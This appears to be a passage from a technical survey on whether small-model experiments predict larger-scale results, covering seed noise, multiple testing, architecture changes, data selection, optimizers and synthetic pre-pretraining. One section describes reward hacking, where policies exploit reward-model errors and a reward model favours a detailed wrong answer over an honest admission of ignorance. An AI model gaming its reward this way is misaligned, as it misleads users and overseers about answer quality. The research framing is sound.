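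Within one pass through the reinforcement learning problems, a 150-million-parameter model that had learned all three styles was writing almost every answer in the TinyGSM style. This switch coincided with the largest rise in accuracy. A 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on the same data moved toward ordinary language instead. A data mix that does well at 150 million parameters because it contains plenty of simple code may therefore help less at 1 billion.

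Reinforcement learning usually settled on the style in which the base model was most accurate. In one pretraining mix containing four copies of OpenMathInstruct1, the 150-million-parameter base model wrote 62% of its answers in that style and 28% in the TinyGSM style, but reinforcement learning moved it to TinyGSM, the more accurate of the two. Doubling the OpenMathInstruct1 data gave a base model with a similar mixture of styles, but reinforcement learning moved this one to the OpenMathInstruct1 style, and its final accuracy was lower.

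The rewards in both studies came from checking answers. A reward model trained on human preferences adds another source of error, because a policy can score higher without giving better answers.

### Why a higher reward can mean worse answers

A reward model only approximates what people want, so training a policy against it also trains the policy to exploit its mistakes, which is called over-optimization or reward hacking. Bai and colleagues wrote an example to test honesty, with two responses to a question about how United States presidential elections work. In one, the assistant admits that it does not know, and in the other it gives a detailed explanation with wrong numbers. Their reward models strongly preferred the detailed response. Training a policy against those models would encourage more answers like it.

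Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as ground truth in place of human judges and called its score the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its labels, and optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each one. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell.

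Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and its starting point, which measures how far the policy has moved. For best-of-N sampling and for reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

α describes how quickly optimization helps at first, and β how quickly it starts to hurt. This β is a fitted constant, not the penalty weight in the RLHF objective. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-N sampling. The gold reward peaks at 1 when d is 2, falls to 0.75 when d is 3 and returns to zero when d is 4. A researcher tracking only the small reward model's score would see steady progress throughout.

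Part of the problem is simple noise. Suppose a reward model's score equals the true reward plus an unrelated random error, both normally distributed. Of any increase in the score, the share that reflects real improvement is

$$\frac{\text{variance of the true reward}}{\text{variance of the true reward} + \text{variance of the error}}$$

If the reward model's errors have the same variance as true quality, a response that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better in true quality. Halving the error variance raises the real improvement to 1.33 points. A more accurate reward model can therefore help the policy without raising the measured reward. This kind of noise would never make the true reward fall, so the decline that Gao and colleagues observed must have a further cause.

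Reward models resisted over-optimization better when they were larger or had more training data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size stayed close to chance, so an experiment with that little preference data could not separate good base models from bad ones. There was also weak evidence that two reward models with the same loss on held-out preference pairs are equally resistant, whatever their size. That loss measures how well a reward model predicts preferences and does not directly measure pretraining perplexity.

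Bai and colleagues saw the same thing with human data. They split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half, then trained policies against one and scored them with the other. The two scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples, after which the reward model used in training gave scores that were too high. Smaller reward models were easier to exploit. When paid workers compared versions of a policy from different points in training, it had improved much less than the reward model had predicted, although part of that gap came from differences between the test prompts and the workers' conversations.

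Gao and colleagues also optimized policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. The larger policy had a higher gold reward but gained less from optimization, perhaps because it had less left to improve. Both policies peaked after moving about the same distance from their starting points, and the gap between the measured and gold rewards was about the same for both.

A better base model might finish with a higher reward but show a smaller increase during RLHF. A team that defines reward gain as the increase from SFT to the end of training could therefore reject the better model. Comparing the final policies using a judge that neither policy trained against avoids this mistake and the inflated scores that come from over-optimization.

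## Whether a small gain is more than noise and holds at larger scale

A perplexity gain within the noise may be luck, and a better benchmark score that comes with it may be luck too. Even a real gain may shrink or vanish in the larger model that a team wants to build.

### The spread between identical runs

Zhao and colleagues compared 19 Transformer modifications at 1.2 billion parameters and trained the unmodified baseline with three seeds. The baseline's average accuracy on 12 benchmarks was 48.20%, 48.15% and 48.53%, a standard deviation of 0.21 points. They treat gains below about 0.5 points as noise. That threshold suits a comparison between one run of a new design and the average of three baseline runs, because the difference has a standard deviation of 0.21 × √(1 + 1/3), or 0.24 points, and twice that is 0.48.

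With only three runs, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.3 points by the standard formula. Three runs each of Softpick and QK-Norm gave standard deviations of 0.13 and 0.15, so a value near the top of that range is unlikely. The paper is also inconsistent about whether each seed changes the order of the training data as well as the starting parameters. If the order stayed fixed, the spread between fully independent runs is probably larger than the one measured.

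Loss can also change with the hardware. Zhao and colleagues retrained the baseline on Nvidia A100 chips, with the same code, data order and settings as on their main hardware. Average accuracy differed by 0.01 points, but loss differed by 0.015 nats, or 1.5% in perplexity. That difference in loss is larger than the gains from Softpick and QK-Norm, the only two improvements with published losses, which beat the baseline by 0.008 and 0.012 nats.

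This does not show that the two loss gains were luck. Every modification ran on the main hardware, so a constant difference between chips would cancel out. The paper does not report how much loss varied between seeds. It lists 32 attention heads for the main baseline and 16 for the A100 one, so unless this is a typo, the two baselines differed slightly in design.

Single benchmarks vary much more than the average of 12. Between the two hardware runs, HellaSwag and PIQA changed by less than half a point, but WinoGrande fell by 2.1 points and BoolQ rose by 2.9. A researcher who judged a new component by WinoGrande alone could see a 2-point change that the component didn't cause.

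The spread determines how many runs a fair test needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of δ at the usual 5% threshold, each design needs roughly

$$n \approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. With σ at 0.21 points, a gain of 0.5 points needs three runs of each design, and a gain of 0.25 points needs 11. Each 1.2-billion-parameter run took about 16 hours on eight chips, so the second test would keep one such machine busy for about 15 days.

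### Testing many changes at once

A 5% threshold lets through one useless change in 20. A team that tests 19 useless changes, with independent results, has a chance of

$$1 - 0.95^{19} = 0.62$$

of finding at least one "significant" effect. Half of these false alarms would be apparent losses, so the chance of at least one false improvement is 38%. The best of 19 useless changes would, on average, beat the baseline by about 0.4 points. Four of the modifications that Zhao and colleagues tested gained between 0.45 and 0.53 points, which is not much more.

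The 19 results are not fully independent because they all use the same three baseline runs. If those runs happened to be weak, many modifications would look better than they are. With a shared baseline, fewer studies have false alarms than with separate baselines, but those that do tend to have several.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Here that lowers the threshold from 5% to 0.26% and raises the gain a modification needs from about 0.4 points to about 0.6. Six modifications passed the uncorrected threshold, and two of them also passed the corrected one. The two were Softpick, which gained 0.9 points, and HybridNorm, which gained 0.7. HybridNorm normalizes the signal before each attention layer but after each feed-forward layer.

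HybridNorm's result is weaker than it looks, because the calculation treats the 0.21-point spread as exact. Pooling all nine repeated runs (three each of the baseline, QK-Norm and Softpick) gives a spread of 0.17 points and lets the test account for uncertainty in that estimate. HybridNorm, which ran only once at this size, then has a 1.3% chance of doing this well by luck, or about 24% after correcting for 19 tests. Softpick's gain remains significant, at about 1% after correction. Its two repeat runs averaged 49.18%, close to the first run's 49.22%, whereas a lucky first result would usually drop on repetition.

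### From 220 million to 3 billion parameters

In the best-known study of whether such changes hold up, Narang and colleagues (2021) tested more than 40 modifications on T5-base, a model of about 220 million parameters, and compared them mainly by pretraining perplexity. Most of the gains disappeared or were within the variation between random seeds. Zhao and colleagues count about five modifications that brought a meaningful improvement. Poor tuning did not seem to explain the failures. Narang and colleagues tried 25 groups of settings for one design, and 23 still did worse than the baseline.

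The 2026 study reached the same general conclusion with an entirely different set of modifications, so the two studies together do not track any single change from 220 million parameters upward. The closest case is Softpick, which its inventors tested on models of up to 340 million parameters, mostly by pretraining loss, and which also helped at 1.2 billion.

Zhao and colleagues then trained some of their designs at 3 billion parameters on the same 23 billion tokens. The table shows the gain in average accuracy over the baseline for the seven promising modifications that finished training.

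| Modification | What it changes | Gain at 1.2B | Gain at 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | Sets below-average attention weights to zero | +0.93 | +0.95 |
| QK-Norm | Rescales the vectors that attention compares | +0.53 | +1.39 |
| Sandwich Norm | Normalizes both before and after each layer | +0.51 | +0.99 |
| ReLU² | Simplifies the feed-forward layers | +0.49 | +0.93 |
| Selective Attention | Lets the model suppress distracting tokens | +0.45 | +1.07 |
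| QK-Norm with GeGLU | Adds a different feed-forward function to QK-Norm | +0.34 | +1.69 |
| Selective Attention with QK-Norm | Combines the two | +0.23 | +1.18 |

All seven stayed ahead of the baseline, while sigmoid attention and AttnRes, two clear failures, stayed far behind it. Four of the seven had passed only the uncorrected threshold at 1.2 billion parameters, so a strict correction would have discarded changes that probably do help.

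The seven gains are all measured against a single 3-billion-parameter baseline run, so they are not independent confirmations. The average gain rose from 0.5 to 1.2 points, which could be an effect of scale or of an unlucky baseline run. Bad luck is unlikely to explain the gains entirely, since even the smallest is more than four times the spread between seeds at 1.2 billion parameters. The test also provides little evidence about small losses, because none of the modifications that finished at 3 billion had scored slightly below the baseline at 1.2 billion.

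The seven models ranked differently at the two sizes. Zhao and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.27 between the sizes, although the scores in their table give −0.43. With only seven models, neither figure is strong evidence, because a random order would give a correlation at least as far from zero as −0.43 about a third of the time. The order at 1.2 billion parameters was also unreliable. QK-Norm, Sandwich Norm, ReLU² and Selective Attention scored within 0.08 points of each other, so different seeds at the same size could have changed their order.

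Zhao and colleagues trained HybridNorm at 3 billion parameters with three seeds, and each time the calculation broke down between steps 2,800 and 3,500 of a planned 44,000. They attribute this to a known instability in which normalizing after a layer lets internal signals grow with depth, and the larger model has 28 layers instead of 24. They kept the training settings fixed, so different settings might prevent the failure. A trial covering the first 8% of training at the larger size would have exposed the problem, but it would have missed the breakdown of HyperConnections, a change to the links between layers, at step 18,300.

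### Selecting training data at 160 million parameters

One test of data choices starts with models well below 1 billion parameters. In *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024) chose pretraining text by measuring the loss of 90 public models on pages from 9,841 websites. They picked the sites where lower loss correlated most strongly with higher benchmark scores, then trained a simple classifier on those sites to select individual pages.

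The researchers first compared seven text-selection methods by pretraining models of 160 million parameters on 3.2 billion tokens. Across eight tests, their own method had an average rank of 1.75, compared with 3.75 for unselected text. A leading handmade filter ranked slightly better (1.375), but only after they chose the right language for each test by hand.

Many data methods look good in small experiments and fail later, so Thrush and colleagues published their plan for larger tests before running them. The tests covered four model sizes from 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters and averaged results over 22 benchmarks. Their method beat the handmade filter when selecting from raw web text, and its lead grew with model size. It brought no benefit when selecting from text that had already been heavily filtered.

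On raw text, the gain in the small models therefore had the same sign as the gain at larger scale but was smaller. The choice of text pool mattered more than scale. In the filtered pool, the correlations between loss and benchmark scores ranged only from 0.23 to 0.33 across websites, so the websites differed little on this measure. A team that tests a data method at 160 million parameters should use the same pool it plans to use for the large model.

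### Optimizers by perplexity and commonsense score

Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) compared 24 optimizers in *OmniOpt*, using Llama-style models with 60 million, 130 million, 350 million and 1 billion parameters. They tuned each optimizer's settings and measured perplexity on C4 web text. Muon had the lowest perplexity at 60 million and 130 million parameters, but APOLLO, which saves memory by compressing its records of past gradients, had the lowest at 1 billion.

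Across 20 of the 24 optimizers, the rank correlation with the perplexity ranking at 1 billion parameters was 0.58 at 60 million parameters, 0.77 at 130 million and 0.74 at 350 million. Comparing an optimizer with AdamW shows whether it helped or hurt. The table groups the other 19 by how they compared with AdamW at 350 million parameters.

| Perplexity at 350M, compared with AdamW | Optimizers | Still or newly ahead of AdamW at 1B |
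|---|---|---|
| More than 2% lower | 9 | 8 |
| About 1% lower or less | 3 | 0 |
| Higher | 7 | 1 |

Leads of more than 2% nearly always lasted, though one of the eight that did shrank to less than 0.1% at the larger size. All three leads of about 1% disappeared. That is a small sample, and Li and colleagues report one perplexity per setting with no measure of variation across seeds. Noise at either size could explain two of the reversals, but the third, AdaBelief, went from 1% ahead to 16% behind. The larger models also trained for more steps, so these comparisons mix model size with training length.

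In a second experiment, Li and colleagues used 12 of the optimizers to train models of 340 million and 1 billion parameters on educational web text, in sequences of 32,000 tokens. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on ten benchmarks, mostly commonsense and science, including HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande. The table gives rank correlations for the models with standard attention. A positive value means that better results on one measure went with better results on the other.

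| Predictor | Outcome | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity at 340M | Perplexity at 1B | 0.84 |
| Perplexity at 340M | Accuracy at 340M | 0.83 |
| Perplexity at 1B | Accuracy at 1B | 0.70 |
| Accuracy at 340M | Accuracy at 1B | 0.61 |
| Perplexity at 340M | Accuracy at 1B | 0.45 |

The last row shows how well optimizers' perplexity on the small model predicts their commonsense scores on the larger one, which is what a team needs to know when it uses small-model tests to choose an optimizer. Both the model size and the measure change, and each change preserves only part of the optimizer ranking. Without APOLLO, which came last on both measures at both sizes among these standard-attention models, the correlation is 0.29.

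The sign of the perplexity difference was a better guide, but only for optimizers that had lower perplexity than AdamW. SOAP, RMNP and MARS-AdamW had lower perplexity at 340 million parameters and higher accuracy than AdamW at 1 billion, by 0.6 to 1.2 points. Eight optimizers had higher perplexity than AdamW at 340 million, but four of them also had higher accuracy at 1 billion, so choosing by small-scale perplexity would have discarded them.

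A small experiment on short sequences can favor an optimizer that does worse on long ones. In 1-billion-parameter models with the same design and web corpus, APOLLO reached a perplexity of 13.5 with 256-token sequences, compared with 14.5 for AdamW. With 32,000-token sequences, APOLLO's perplexity was 35.4 and AdamW's was 21.9. Li and colleagues suggest that longer text makes gradients more complex, so compressing them, as APOLLO does, loses more information.

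### Synthetic data before pretraining

Some teams briefly train a new model on artificial sequences, such as matching brackets, before training it on real text. Earlier studies reported gains from this, but on models of at most 1 billion parameters and usually with fewer than 2 billion tokens. *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 21 billion tokens of ordinary pretraining on each of four text mixtures. The table shows how much 500 steps of training on bracket sequences raised average accuracy on ten benchmarks.

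| Pretraining text | 500M parameters | 1B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 (web text only) | +0.3 | +2.2 | +1.3 |
| SmolLM3 mixture | +1.0 | +1.7 | +1.8 |
| OLMo 3 mixture | +0.7 | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| Marin mixture | +1.4 | +2.0 | +1.9 |

Every gain at 500 million parameters was positive, and three of the four mixtures still showed a gain at both larger sizes. The gain on the OLMo 3 mixture disappeared, and Yamaguchi and colleagues could not explain why. The ranking of the gains at 500 million parameters was again a poor predictor of the ranking at larger sizes, since C4 had the smallest gain at 500 million and the largest at 1 billion. Training on ordinary text for the same 500 steps changed scores by only −0.2 to +0.4 points on average, so the benefit did not come from extra training.

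The gains also lasted through longer training. After 100 billion tokens, the warmed-up models with 3 billion parameters were still ahead by 1.6 points on C4 and 1.2 on Marin. On Marin, a warmed-up model scored 62.3% after 63 billion tokens, while the ordinary one needed 84 billion to reach 62.0%. Models with 7 billion parameters were tested only on Marin, where the average gain narrowed to 0.6 points.

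Each figure in the table averages six checkpoints from the second half of training. Final-checkpoint gains differed from these averages by 0.54 points on average, which is as large as the gains researchers often hope to detect. Averaging checkpoints requires no extra training, but it does not replace training with several seeds, because all six checkpoints come from one run. Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated the Marin comparison at 3 billion parameters with three seeds and found gains of 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points.

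The results did not support the explanation from earlier small studies that bracket sequences teach a model something like grammar. Scores on a grammar test rose and fell without a pattern, and sequences that require a model to find a specific earlier position helped whether or not they had a grammar. A task that only required removing duplicates lowered average accuracy by 7.2 points. The researchers judged all these models by benchmark scores, so the experiment does not show whether perplexity would have revealed the gains.

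### What a small test can support

A small test is better at showing whether a change helps than at showing which of several helpful changes is best. It can show that a change helps at larger scale only if the lead clearly exceeds the noise and the larger model will use similar data and text lengths. Training must also remain stable at the larger size, as HybridNorm illustrates. These experiments all scored base models, so they do not show whether a helpful change would still help after fine-tuning.

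A team may lose little by failing to pick the best candidate if every candidate on its shortlist is a real improvement. A team that picked Softpick because it led at 1.2 billion parameters would have gained 0.95 points at 3 billion, compared with 1.69 for the best choice. A change whose small-scale lead was only noise could bring no gain.
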